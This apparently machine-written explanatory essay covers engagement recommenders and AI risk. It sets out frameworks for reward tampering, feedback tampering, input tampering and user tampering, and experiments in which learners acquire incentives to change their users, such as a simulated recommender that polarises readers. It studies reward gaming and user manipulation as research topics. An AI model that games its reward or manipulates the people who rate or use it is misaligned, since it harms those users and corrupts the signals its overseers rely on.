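# Engagement Products and AI Risk: The User as Source of Reward and the User as Trained Learner

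## Two ways an engagement product can act on the person using it

An engagement product is a feed, game, app or chatbot that its makers build or tune to raise measured use, such as clicks, time or return visits. People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence often cite these products as an early case of software that "hacks" its users. The word covers two processes. In one, a system raises its score by influencing the people whose clicks or ratings make up the score. In the other, the product controls the rewards a person receives and so trains that person's habits. Both can happen in the same app at once, so writers can easily describe one while arguing about the other.

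Each clip a person watches on a video feed is an event in two learning processes, one in the product and one in the person. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) summarises figures that Washington Post journalists and researchers gathered from 800 American TikTok users over five months. Heavy users opened the app about twenty times a day, while light users went from four times a day to eight. Heavy users watched for around four hours a day, and by the end of the period they swiped to a new clip roughly every ten seconds. If they kept up that pace for all four hours, they saw about 1,400 clips a day.

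### The feed as learner

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. An *agent* is anything that perceives and acts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell notes in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the word, as AI researchers use it, "carries no connotation of acting on behalf of another". The agent acts on its *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, the state changes, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The agent picks actions using a rule called its *policy*, and it learns by adjusting the policy to increase its total reward.

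Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a toy example, a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. Its reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) - (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

and a standard agent looks for the policy that makes the expected sum $R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_m$ as large as possible. The sum matters. *KLAN* (2025), a paper about the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, contrasts reinforcement learning with older methods that optimise one recommendation at a time. When later rewards count too, an action can pay off through what it does to the state, even if it earns little right away.

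The formula doesn't include the reason anyone would want diamonds in the goal area. That reason is part of the *intended task*, which is what the designer hopes to get done by having an agent maximise the reward. For a social media feed, Everitt and colleagues give the intended task as serving useful content. Nobody has a formula for "useful", but an operator does have *engagement metrics*, which are counts of use that the app already logs, such as clicks, seconds watched, time in the app, and whether the person came back this week. An engagement metric becomes a reward when someone sets a learning system to increase it. The *product's reward* is whatever number the system or its operator maximises.

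Kuaishou is open about doing this. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the company's recommender with playing time as the reward. Its engineers chose playing time because it is the densest feedback viewers give and closely tracks the measures they care about most, including how long people stay in the app. Raw seconds would favour long clips, so they sort the videos in a user's history into buckets by length and score a new clip by where its playing time ranks within its bucket. If our viewer watches a two-minute clip for longer than nine in ten of the other clips of about that length, it would score around 0.9.

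The engineers add that taking rewards from real user feedback can avoid "reward hacking". That seems right for one danger. Their earlier version used a separate model to score recommendations, and a recommender can learn to exploit such a model's errors. Removing the model prevents this, but the recommender can still influence the viewer.

*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) compares that earlier version of the recommender with and without its reinforcement learning reward. The reward raised app stay time by 0.26% on the main app and by 0.22% on Kuaishou Lite. These effects are small, and they don't show whether anyone's tastes changed.

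The learner on the product's side can also be a team of people, which learns more slowly than software but has the same reward. In *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 docudrama (transcript on Scraps from the Loft, 2020), former Facebook employee Sandy Parakilas describes companies constantly running small experiments on users and so finding the best way to get them to do what the company wants.

### The person as learner

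In the reverse description, the woman is the agent and the app is her environment. Her actions are picking up the phone, opening the app, swiping, and staying. Her reward is the *felt reward*, whatever her brain registers as rewarding, such as a funny clip or a like on her comment. Most swipes bring little, but a few make her laugh. Her policy is a habit, such as reaching for the phone whenever a conversation pauses. On this description, her forty checks a day are a habit that the app trained by controlling what arrives and when.

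| Term | The feed as learner | The person as learner |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The recommender, or the team that tunes it | The woman with the phone |
| Environment | The woman, with her tastes, mood and history | The app and what it serves |
| Action | Choosing the next clip | Opening the app, swiping, staying |
| Reward | The product's reward: seconds watched, return visits | The felt reward: a laugh, a like |
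| Policy | The rule that matches clips to viewers | The habit of checking |

The middle column shows the *reward source framing*, in which the system is the learner and the user supplies its reward. The right-hand column shows the *trained learner framing*, in which the user is the learner and the product controls the rewards. The same five words fit both framings because they were meant to be general. Russell's essay, for example, applies "agent" to humans, robots, corporations and even thermostats.

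Either description can hold without the other. A slot machine with fixed odds learns nothing about the gambler, but the gambler can still pick up a habit from it. A recommender might learn that our viewer likes dog videos and show them to her without changing her tastes or habits.

### Four roles for one person

The framings are easy to confuse because the user has several roles at once. She can supply the reward, be part of the environment, be a learner, and be the party whose interests the system should serve.

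A case study in *Balancing Interpretability and Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), built on Kuaishou viewing data, treats the viewer both as part of the environment, through her profile, and as the source of the reward, through her feedback. The study divides each viewer's day into runs of six consecutive videos. The state combines the current video's features with the viewer's profile, the action is the next video to recommend, and the reward is a number between −1 and 6 that reflects the viewer's feedback.

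The user does not have to be a learner for any of this to work. In one simplified set-up, the same researchers give the user a preference that is "static yet unknown", so the system can discover it but viewing cannot change it. That set-up does not cover a real viewer whose time on the app on Tuesday affects what she opens on Wednesday.

Engineers tend to merge the user's role as interested party into the user's role as reward supplier. The Kuaishou case study says its score represents overall user satisfaction. *KLAN* presents cumulative reward as a way to maximise long-term satisfaction, and *OneRec Technical Report* treats longer stays, together with more videos viewed, as a better experience for the user. These are assumptions. People stay longer in apps they enjoy, but also in apps they can't put down, and stay time alone doesn't distinguish the two.

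Everitt and colleagues discuss a hypothesis from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media algorithms influence users' emotional state to generate more likes. They count this as tampering with the reward process, which roughly means improperly influencing whatever produces the reward, if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms' intended task is to serve useful content. The second condition is open to dispute. Several people in *The Social Dilemma* argue that advertisers are the real customers of these companies, and if so, the system may be doing just what its operator intends. Whether it *should* serve the user is a moral question that we can't settle by examining the system's logs.

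A single clip can put the viewer in all four roles. Suppose she watches all twelve seconds of a clip in which a man drops a wedding cake, and laughs. The product logs her viewing time, which counts towards its reward. Her profile changes slightly, and the next recommendation depends on it. The laugh makes her slightly more likely to reach for the phone the next time she is bored. It is also one in the morning and she starts work at seven, so a feed that served her interests might not have kept her up.

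Outside engagement products, different parties fill these roles. A paid rater who scores a chatbot's answers supplies the reward for a system that other people will use. A laboratory rat can be a learner in an apparatus that nobody designed for its benefit.

### Wireheading and the rats of 1954

AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, defines *wireheading*, a common term in AI safety, as stimulating an agent's reward mechanism directly instead of achieving the agent's goals in the world. The reward signal rises but no longer tracks what it normally does. The term goes back to experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains, which began with Olds and Milner's *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954).

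According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), James Olds was using a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into the brain of a rat loose in an open field when he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst. He and Peter Milner then let rats trigger the current themselves. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* says that for three hours, each press of a large lever sent current through the electrode, and for another thirty minutes the lever did nothing. The experimenters recorded the share of thirty-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once, and compared the two periods. With the electrode in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, rats pressed often and for long stretches, though they got nothing but the current. At some other sites they avoided it as much as they could,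 and at many it made no difference.

Retellings tend to describe more extreme behavior. According to AISafety.info, some of the rats kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst, and Everitt and colleagues write that the rats forgot to eat and sleep. A rat can't starve in a three-hour session, so at least the deaths must come from other experiments.

Olds's two setups differed in who controlled the stimulation, which matters when comparing them to engagement products. In the open field, Olds decided when the current came, and the rat learned where to go. In the box, the rat stimulated itself. A feed is closer to the open field, since somebody else decides when the good clip arrives. But a clip reaches the brain through the eyes and ears rather than an electrode, and a laugh at a funny video may be a response to the same things that normally make people laugh. A feed's resemblance to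 a lever is therefore not enough to justify calling it wireheading.

The word has also become ambiguous, like "hacking". AISafety.info gives two uses for it in discussions of AI: a machine that sets its own reward to the maximum, and a machine that makes people feel good directly, for instance by giving them large doses of heroin.

### Where the learner changes

The best-known passage on feeds and AI risk comes near the start of *Human Compatible*, where Russell considers algorithms that maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. He writes that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to present things people like. Up to this point in the passage, the algorithm has been learning about a user whose tastes are fixed. If her tastes change, she must be learning something too, but Russell doesn't say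 how. She might be learning from rewards, or she might have read a persuasive article. He soon returns to the machine, which "learns how to modify the state of its environment", namely the user's mind.

Nearly all of the passage belongs to the reward source framing, but it depends on that one sentence about the user. If nothing a feed can show people changes their preferences, there is no such strategy for the algorithm to find. A reader raised this point in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of whether there is evidence that recommender systems are changing what people want. The reader accepts that a sophisticated enough system would change preferences, but expects that for present algorithms the gains from doing so are too small to detect beside the larger gains from showing people what they already like. The reader also distinguishes introducing someone to a new channel from changing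 their preferences. This seems a fair challenge to a claim about present systems, and Russell does not answer it in the passage. He made the claim again in his 2021 Reith Lectures, which the New Statesman (2021) quoted.

*The Social Dilemma* first presents the user as the learner. Joe Toscano, a former Google employee, describes pulling down to refresh a feed as "positive intermittent reinforcement". Tristan Harris, once a design ethicist at Google, compares it to a slot machine and talks of wanting to "implant, inside of you, an unconscious habit". A few minutes later, Harris describes the machine as the learner when he says AI is used to "reverse-engineer what elicits responses from us". Chamath Palihapitiya, Facebook's former head of growth, then combines the two ideas. He says the company aimed to "psychologically figure out how to manipulate you", which is learning by the company, and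 to "give you back that dopamine hit", which is a reward for the user.

Harris ends the sequence by saying that social media "has its own goals" and pursues them "by using your psychology against you". The slot machine example can't support that conclusion, because a slot machine builds habits with fixed odds and no goals. Jeff Seibert, a former Twitter executive, is easier to follow because he describes only one learner, the computer. The company gives it an outcome to reach, and it gets slightly better every day at picking posts that keep people in the product.

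The two descriptions also call for different evidence. A study showing that people open an app without meaning to is evidence about what the person has learned. To show that a recommender has learned to change people, researchers would want evidence that it passes over the clip most likely to earn a click today because another clip makes the viewer click more next month. So when an argument about AI risk cites a feed, a slot machine or a chatbot, the evidence it needs depends on which description it relies on.

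## When changing the user counts as tampering with a reward

Suppose researchers did find a recommender that passes over today's best clip because another clip makes the viewer click more next month. They could still disagree about whether it had tampered with its reward. Everitt and colleagues would say it had, provided the company meant the feed to be useful. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, would say it left the reward alone and changed the viewer, who is part of the world the system acts on. The distinction matters because a company that wants to stop the behaviour has to know which part of the system to fix.

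### Observed reward and intended reward

Everitt and colleagues separate the *observed reward*, which the agent receives, from the *intended reward*, which would encourage it to do the intended task. They write the two as

$$R_t = R(S_t;\,\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\,\Theta_*)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $R$ is the reward function, which turns a state into a number. $\Theta$ (theta) stands for the function's settings. $\Theta_t$ are the settings at time $t$, and $\Theta_*$ are the settings that fit the intended task.

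One version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid puts the settings where the agent can reach them. The reward is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

and each setting is a tile on the floor, worth +1 or −1, which flips when the agent stands on it. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits the user, the settings change to the intended ones, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. They start out the wrong way round, so an agent that never meets the user earns points for gathering rocks.

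An agent that maximises observed reward can do better than gathering only diamonds or only rocks by setting both tiles to +1 and gathering everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2, while the intended reward is 1 − 1 = 0.

Everitt and colleagues need two more facts before they call this tampering. Somebody has to regard those tiles as the reward function, and the user has to be relying on some conditions, in this case that the agent won't walk around the user or step on the tiles. The agent tampers with its reward function when it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions. A standard list of states, actions and rewards contains neither fact, so nobody can tell from the list alone whether the agent tampered.

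When people train or update the reward function, an agent can also influence it by affecting the feedback they give. This is *feedback tampering*, which Everitt and colleagues treat as one form of reward function tampering. A simple case is an agent that walks around the user to avoid a correction.

In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's view of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The function stays the same, but its input no longer matches the real diamonds in the goal area. Everitt and colleagues call this *input tampering*, which they define as changing the relationship between the function's input and the features that matter for the task, beyond the range the designer intended. Turning its head also changes the agent's view, but this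 isn't tampering because the designer expected it.

An agent *games* a reward function when it collects reward through a flaw in the function without changing the process that produces the reward. Anthropic describes the same problem in AI models as satisfying the letter of their training but not necessarily its spirit. If the counter on the grid registered glass as diamond, an agent that gathered glass would be gaming it. Gaming and tampering overlap in one case, because Everitt and colleagues also describe input tampering as a variety of gaming, in which the agent feeds the function misleading inputs.

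A feed that maximises likes could in principle do any of these things:

| Kind | What the system influences | Example on a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function tampering | The rule that turns outcomes into reward | Altering the program so that each like counts double |
| Feedback tampering | The human feedback that trains the rule | Swaying the people whose ratings decide which posts score well |
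| Input tampering | The link between what the rule reads and what the designer wants | Keeping a viewer so angry that she likes posts whether or not they are any use to her |
| Gaming | Nothing in the reward process | Serving clickbait that viewers like her already fall for |

### How a diagram shows a reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to work out when an agent could gain by tampering. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. An analyst looks for such a goal by following the arrows from a decision, through the event, to a reward.

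In the grid with the settings on the floor, one such path is $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. The agent takes an action $A_1$, a diamond moves into the goal area, and the reward goes up. On another path, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, the agent steps on a tile, the setting flips, and the same arrangement of rocks and diamonds earns more reward. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, so the path through $\Theta_2$ doesn't help the user.

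Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give an exact version of this test. Take a variable $X$, such as a viewer's opinions, and imagine that the agent's choice could affect the reward only by way of $X$. If the choice would still matter, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$. In symbols, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \text{observations}\,]$$

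where $U$ is the total reward, and $U_{X_d}$ is what the total would be if $X$ took the value that decision $d$ gives it while nothing else responded to $d$. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path runs from the decision through $X$ to a reward.

Their example is a recommender that maximises clicks. The opinions a viewer already holds affect what she clicks, so the recommender would benefit from setting them if it could. But no arrow runs from the posts it shows to the opinions she held before reading them, so it has no incentive to control those. It does have an incentive to control her opinions after she reads the posts, because the posts can change them and they affect her later clicks. For instance, it might show her posts that stir strong emotions because an emotional person's clicks are easier to predict.

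In these diagrams, a missing path rules out an instrumental goal, but a path only means there could be one, because an arrow marks a possible effect and the actual effect may be zero. The diagrams also can't show how strong an incentive is, so the forum reader who expected any gain from changing people to be too small to detect could accept every arrow.

### Whose task is it?

Everitt and colleagues count a feed that stirs up emotions to get likes as tampering only if its intended task is to serve useful content. In a made-up example, an operator wants to serve useful posts and uses likes as a stand-in. A calm viewer likes 30 posts a week, all of them useful. The feed then learns to keep her angry, and she likes 50 posts a week, 10 of them useful. The observed reward rises from 30 to 50 while the intended reward, counted in useful posts she likes, falls from 30 to 10, which is the pattern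 Everitt and colleagues worry about.

Now suppose the operator only ever wanted likes, perhaps because it sells advertising against them. Then $\Theta_*$ and $\Theta_t$ are the same, and the intended reward has also gone up from 30 to 50. The viewer is as angry as in the previous case and the server logs are identical, but the feed has done its task well and has not tampered with anything.

Some operators fall in between. In *Agent Incentives*, the designers of the recommender want clicks, but they don't want the system to use polarising content to make the user click more predictably. They have the same goal as the advertiser plus a restriction on how to reach it. A feed that polarised the user would break that restriction even if it produced the clicks they wanted.

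So anyone who says that feeds already tamper with their rewards is also making a claim about what the companies want from the feeds. That claim may be hard to check, because an operator that equates longer stays with a better experience, as Kuaishou's engineers do, would describe its task the same way whether it wanted engagement or wanted to serve people. "Tampering", in this sense, is also a wrong done to the designer. If an operator wants viewers to be angry, a feed that angers them isn't tampering, even though that operator may harm them more than one who doesn't want this.

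### The objection that the viewer is part of the world

Kasirzadeh and Evans think that most recommenders don't tamper with their reward when they change a user, whatever the operator wants. In their model, the state is a record of recent behaviour, such as the user's clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day. An action is a recommended article. The reward comes from comparing the record before and after, so a new click earns a point. Somebody specified this reward function in advance, and the user can't alter it. She does affect the *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore say that a recommender that changes her is engaged in "transition tampering".

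Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish changing a viewer from tampering with a reward function, though they admit it is tempting to equate the two because her response decides whether a recommendation earns any reward. They list several ways she differs from the settings on the grid. Her tastes are a hidden setting of the transition function, and they change when the recommender acts, whereas the intended settings $\Theta_*$ stay fixed whatever the agent does. A recommender also usually keeps no explicit estimate of her tastes, while in their account of reward function tampering the agent has a model of the intended settings and can corrupt it. This last difference is the least secure because it depends on how engineers build recommenders, and, as they note, some researchers do model tastes explicitly.

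Kasirzadeh and Evans use two imaginary students to show why a diagram needs to include users' tastes. Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has the same record for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics, so the record leaves out something that affects the next click. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this $\theta^T$, where the $T$ marks it as belonging to the transition function, and add an arrow to it from past recommendations, since what people read can change what interests them.

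With that arrow in place, the diagram contains the path

$$A_x \to \theta^T_{x+1} \to S_{x+2} \to R_{x+1}$$

At step $x$ the system recommends something that changes the viewer's tastes by the next step. Her changed tastes affect whether she clicks on the next recommendation, and the system earns a reward if she does. In the shorter, ordinary path, $A_x \to S_{x+1} \to R_x$, the system recommends an article, she clicks, and the system earns a reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard paths that run only through the click record as intended and safe. That is too generous, because clickbait earns its clicks through such a path.

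Their objection works against reward function tampering. If the reward is a fixed count of clicks, a feed that changes a viewer's tastes has not changed the reward function. But they compare their case only with this kind of tampering, and input tampering seems a closer fit. Input tampering also leaves the function fixed, but it changes the relationship between the function's input, here a click or a like, and what the designer wanted that input to indicate.

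Everitt and colleagues define that relationship loosely, by how the input would respond if someone changed a feature that matters for the task. An operator could test this on a feed by swapping some useful posts for useless ones and counting the likes. If likes from calm viewers drop sharply after the swap but likes from angry viewers hardly change, making viewers angry has damaged the input. For an operator who wanted useful posts, making viewers angry would be reward tampering even if the way likes are counted stayed the same.

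A change of taste is harder to classify. Suppose the feed gets our viewer interested in cooking. Cooking clips may now be useful to her, and her likes may track usefulness as well as before. Whether the input is now wrong depends on whether the designer meant to serve her original tastes or her current ones. So a feed can change someone's preferences without tampering with its input, and it can also tamper with its input by altering only her mood.

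### Learnable and exploited

Kasirzadeh and Evans give two definitions for their concept of *user tampering*. User tampering is *learnable* for a recommendation algorithm if and only if the algorithm has an instrumental goal to affect the user's tastes at some step, that is, at least one of the variables $\theta^T_t$. This definition concerns what the system could gain from tampering, so it can hold for a recommender that never discovers the strategy.

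For the other definition, let $\pi$ be the policy the system has learned. Let $\pi'$ be the policy that the same learning process would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on the user's later preferences. The system *exploits* user tampering if and only if there is some state $s_t$ in which

$$\pi(s_t) \neq \pi'(s_t)$$

The recommender suggests something it would not have suggested if people's tastes were fixed. The paper then reports a simulation in which a recommender learned to do this.

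Neither definition mentions an intended task. This is an advantage over the framework of Everitt and colleagues, because the definitions apply even to an operator who wants only engagement. We can say that the operator's feed tampers with its users even though it doesn't tamper with its reward. The drawback is that the definitions also cover cases few people would object to. For example, a chess channel might show beginners' lessons because they lead people to enjoy (and click on) grandmaster games later. If the channel would have skipped the lessons had people's tastes been fixed, it exploits user tampering.

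The definition of exploiting also has a more technical problem. Imagine a recommender that maximises only the next click. It has no instrumental goal to change anyone's tastes, because the benefit would come in later clicks, which it ignores, so it cannot learn user tampering. Suppose it has shown a viewer ten cooking clips, of which she clicked three, and ten dog clips, of which she clicked four. In the real world, a taste for cooking grows with exposure, so the three clicks came late in the run and her chance of clicking the next cooking clip is 50%. In the hypothetical world of fixed tastes, her estimated chance is about 30%, based on three clicks out of ten. Her chance of clicking the next dog clip is 40% in both worlds. The recommender therefore shows cooking in the real world and dogs in the hypothetical one.

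It therefore meets the definition of exploiting user tampering, even though it only kept up with a change that had already happened. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe learnability as a necessary condition for tampering, so their definitions conflict in this case. A chance difference between two training runs could also satisfy the definition. A better comparison might be a recommender that tracks the viewer's changing tastes but selects what to show without accounting for its own effect on them.

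### A fixed click counter

The dispute is easier to settle for particular designs than in general. A person is a source of reward in the loose sense whenever her behaviour affects the score, but in the strict sense only if her judgement sets the reward function, so that a change in her changes $\Theta_t$.

When a counter gives one point per click, the viewer is not a reward source in the strict sense. The rule stays the same after the feed changes her. She supplies the input to the counter, so Kasirzadeh and Evans are right to place her in the environment.

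Even if the company secured the counting program, the system could still gain reward by changing a user's tastes. Everitt and colleagues propose designs in which an agent judges its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from altering future ones, but that doesn't help when the function never changes. The company would have to change what it counts, or stop the system from gaining by its effects on people. Because the counter is fixed, a feed that changed its viewers would show that a system can find an indirect way to gain reward, but it would not be an example of a system rewriting its own reward function.

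Real engagement rewards can be less fixed than this. Kuaishou's recommender ranks each clip's playing time against the viewer's own history, so a run of dull clips would lower the standard for later clips. There is no evidence that the system lowers the standard in this way, but the viewer's past behaviour does help set the standard used to measure her later behaviour. Whether she sets the reward therefore depends on whether an analyst puts that history in the state or in $\Theta_t$.

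### A reward model trained on ratings

A *reward model* is a program that learns from people's ratings to predict how they would rate something new. Its predictions serve as the reward for another system, such as a chatbot. The raters are reward sources in the strict sense, because their judgements set $\Theta_t$, at least while the company keeps training the reward model. The chatbot's users are reward sources only if the company collects ratings from them too.

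If the reward model is retrained on raters' judgements, a chatbot's answers can affect its later reward by influencing those judgements. A chatbot that made its raters easier to please would be tampering with feedback, and the objection of Kasirzadeh and Evans would not apply, because the reward function really changes. But not every influence on a rater is tampering. Someone who learns a fact from an answer, and rates later answers more accurately as a result, is still giving the kind of feedback the designer wanted. To distinguish tampering from acceptable influence, the designer has to specify what the ratings should reflect, such as the rater's informed opinion. This is the same kind of condition as the rule in the grid that the agent should not walk around the user.

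If the company stops training the model, no one who uses the chatbot after that can change the reward, but the system can still game it. DeepMind (2020) notes that a reward function learned from human feedback may fail to match the designer's preferences, and a system can collect reward wherever the two differ.

*Agent Incentives* suggests rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. The user's influenced opinions then no longer lie on a path to the reward in the paper's diagram, so the diagram no longer shows an incentive to control them. A frozen model of the user might therefore seem to remove any reason to influence people.

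*Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper on how to tell from experiments which parts of a system are agents, finds a gap in this argument. Engineers commonly train such a model on past users' behaviour, which earlier recommendations had already affected. Suppose the logs show that people who saw an outrageous post clicked on more political posts that evening. A model trained to predict the evening's clicks will give an outrageous post a high score. The recommender then has an incentive to serve one, even though the current user can't affect its reward. If people in the logs had reacted differently to outrage, both the model and the policy would have been different.

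To avoid this danger, Everitt and colleagues say in *Agent Incentives* that the prediction has to be about whether the *original* user would click. They suggest training the model to predict how each post would do if the system offered it on its own. But the diagram looks the same whether or not the engineers follow this advice. *Discovering Agents* concludes that analysts can trust this kind of diagram only when the rule behind each variable, apart from the agent's decisions, is independent of the rules behind the others. It lists an earlier version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's paper among the work this affects. A click counter seems to meet this condition easily, since the rule "one point per click" doesn't depend on how people react to anything. For a reward model trained on behaviour, an analyst has to find out where the training data came from before drawing conclusions from the diagram.

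### A thumbs-up used directly

A chatbot company could skip the reward model and simply give the system one point for each thumbs-up and subtract one for each thumbs-down. Formally, this is another fixed counter that takes a button press and returns a number, so someone who accepted the objection about clicks could treat the user as part of the environment here too.

But we can also draw the boundary so that the reward function takes in an *answer* and returns a verdict. The user is then the reward function, her standards are $\Theta_t$, and a chatbot that made her more lenient would have changed its reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans show in an appendix how freely these diagrams can be drawn. When the reward depends on observations that the state leaves out, such as how long someone stays on an article, they add a second hidden variable for the user, $\theta^R$, which affects how she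 responds. The user is the same as before, and the designers have only decided to reward something else about her behaviour.

There is some reason to prefer the diagram that treats the user as the reward function. Everitt and colleagues distinguish a reward function from the process that feeds it partly by how easily each can be queried. A reward function takes a definite input, and someone can run it on any input they choose. The process that feeds it takes in the whole state of the world, so it is much harder to query. A person rating an answer is somewhat like the function, since an experimenter can show her a text and ask for a verdict as often as she is willing to give one. A click on a feed depends more on the time of day, what else is on the screen, and how bored she is. This is only a difference of degree, because people also rate answers differently when they are tired. Still, when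 a company asks someone for a verdict and uses it to decide what counts as a good answer, it makes sense to call her a reward source in the strict sense.

This answer gives the company something to test. Suppose a chatbot's thumbs-up rate climbs over three months. Its answers may have improved, it may have learned to flatter people who always liked flattery (which would be gaming), or its users' standards may have dropped. To check for the last of these, the company could take a set of answers that users rated at the start and ask the same people to rate them again, mixed in with others so that they don't recognise them. If the old answers now get more thumbs-up than before, the people have changed. A comparison group who had not used the chatbot in between would help show whether the chatbot was responsible.

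## Experiments on systems that learn to influence their users

If the old answers got more thumbs-up the second time, the company would know that its users had changed, but not whether the chatbot had *learned* to change them. A feed full of cooking clips, for example, can give people a taste for cooking by accident. A system can learn to change its users only if three conditions hold. Its actions must be able to change the user (*influence*). The changed user must bring in more reward than the unchanged user would have (*payoff*). And the training process must attribute some of that later reward to the action that caused the change (*credit*).

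Credit is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the feed shows our viewer a clip about sharpening knives. She skips it, so the feed loses a click that a dog clip would probably have earned. But the clip leaves her a little curious about cooking, and she clicks on more cooking clips for the next month. If training counts only the next click, the recommender becomes less likely to show the knife clip again, but if training adds up a month of clicks, the same clip may count as a success.

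Engineers who don't want a recommender to learn to influence its users might therefore train it for immediate reward only, but this can fail. Researchers call a learner trained this way *myopic*.

### How a myopic learner can get credit for later reward

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change their own future inputs. One example is a news outlet whose inflammatory stories drive away moderate readers, leaving an audience whose clicks are easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance, and *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough training and capacity. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. An incentive is present when the system can influence its future inputs and benefits from doing so, and it is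 revealed when training also credits the behaviour for that benefit.

Their clearest test is a game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward is

$$R_t = [\text{cooperated at } t-1] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\text{cooperates at } t] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Cooperating costs half a point now and brings in a full point next round. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −½. But the researchers set the agent to care only about the current round, so it ought to defect every time.

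Ordinary learners did defect. The researchers then added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning machine learning systems. Many learners train in parallel, and the program regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though nobody had changed the reward or told any agent to look ahead. This happened because an agent that has been cooperating earns points from its own earlier cooperation, which raises its score when the program compares agents, so the program copies it.

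One simple algorithm, which keeps a running estimate of what each move earns, failed the test even without selection. In three runs out of five, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it mostly repeats its last move, it usually cooperates in rounds that follow cooperation, when rewards are higher. Its estimate then credits the current move with points that the previous move earned.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Putting an article in the top slot always made the type of reader who saw it more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made it shift readers' interests faster and further. The extra shift appeared only once accuracy passed about 60%, so a weak recommender didn't learn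 the strategy. Krueger and colleagues stress that the simulated readers changed because they were programmed to, so the experiment is evidence about training methods but not about real readers.

Companies already run something like this outer round of selection. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* describes rewarding a recommender for how long people watch each clip, but comparing versions in live tests by how long people stay in the app. In one test, the version trained on live viewing raised stay time by 0.299%, and the version trained on a reward model raised it by 0.269%. A company that keeps whichever version does better on this measure selects for everything that raised stay time, which could include a change in viewers' habits during the test.

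How much credit a version gets for changing a user depends on the design of the test. If our viewer has the same version for three weeks, that version can benefit in the third week from changing her in the first. If the app picked a version at random each time she opened it, all the versions would share the benefit, so none would gain an advantage in the comparison. Krueger and colleagues tried a similar safeguard, rotating their learners through copies of the environment. It mostly worked in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the news simulation.

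I expect a typical company's tests to have a much weaker effect than these experiments did, because choosing between two versions once a month involves far less selection than repeated rounds among dozens of learners.

### A recommender that polarises simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans supply the credit directly, by training a recommender to maximise its clicks over a whole session. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to one simulated reader, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A click earns one point. Each reader has a hidden probability of clicking on an article from each source:

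| Simulated reader | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a polarising effect into these simulated readers. Whenever the recommender shows a left-wing reader a right-wing article, the program multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the result at 0.75. Right-wing readers react to left-wing articles in the same way, but the centrist does not. The researchers based the effect on studies of social media users who became more partisan after seeing content from the other side, though they call their version greatly simplified.

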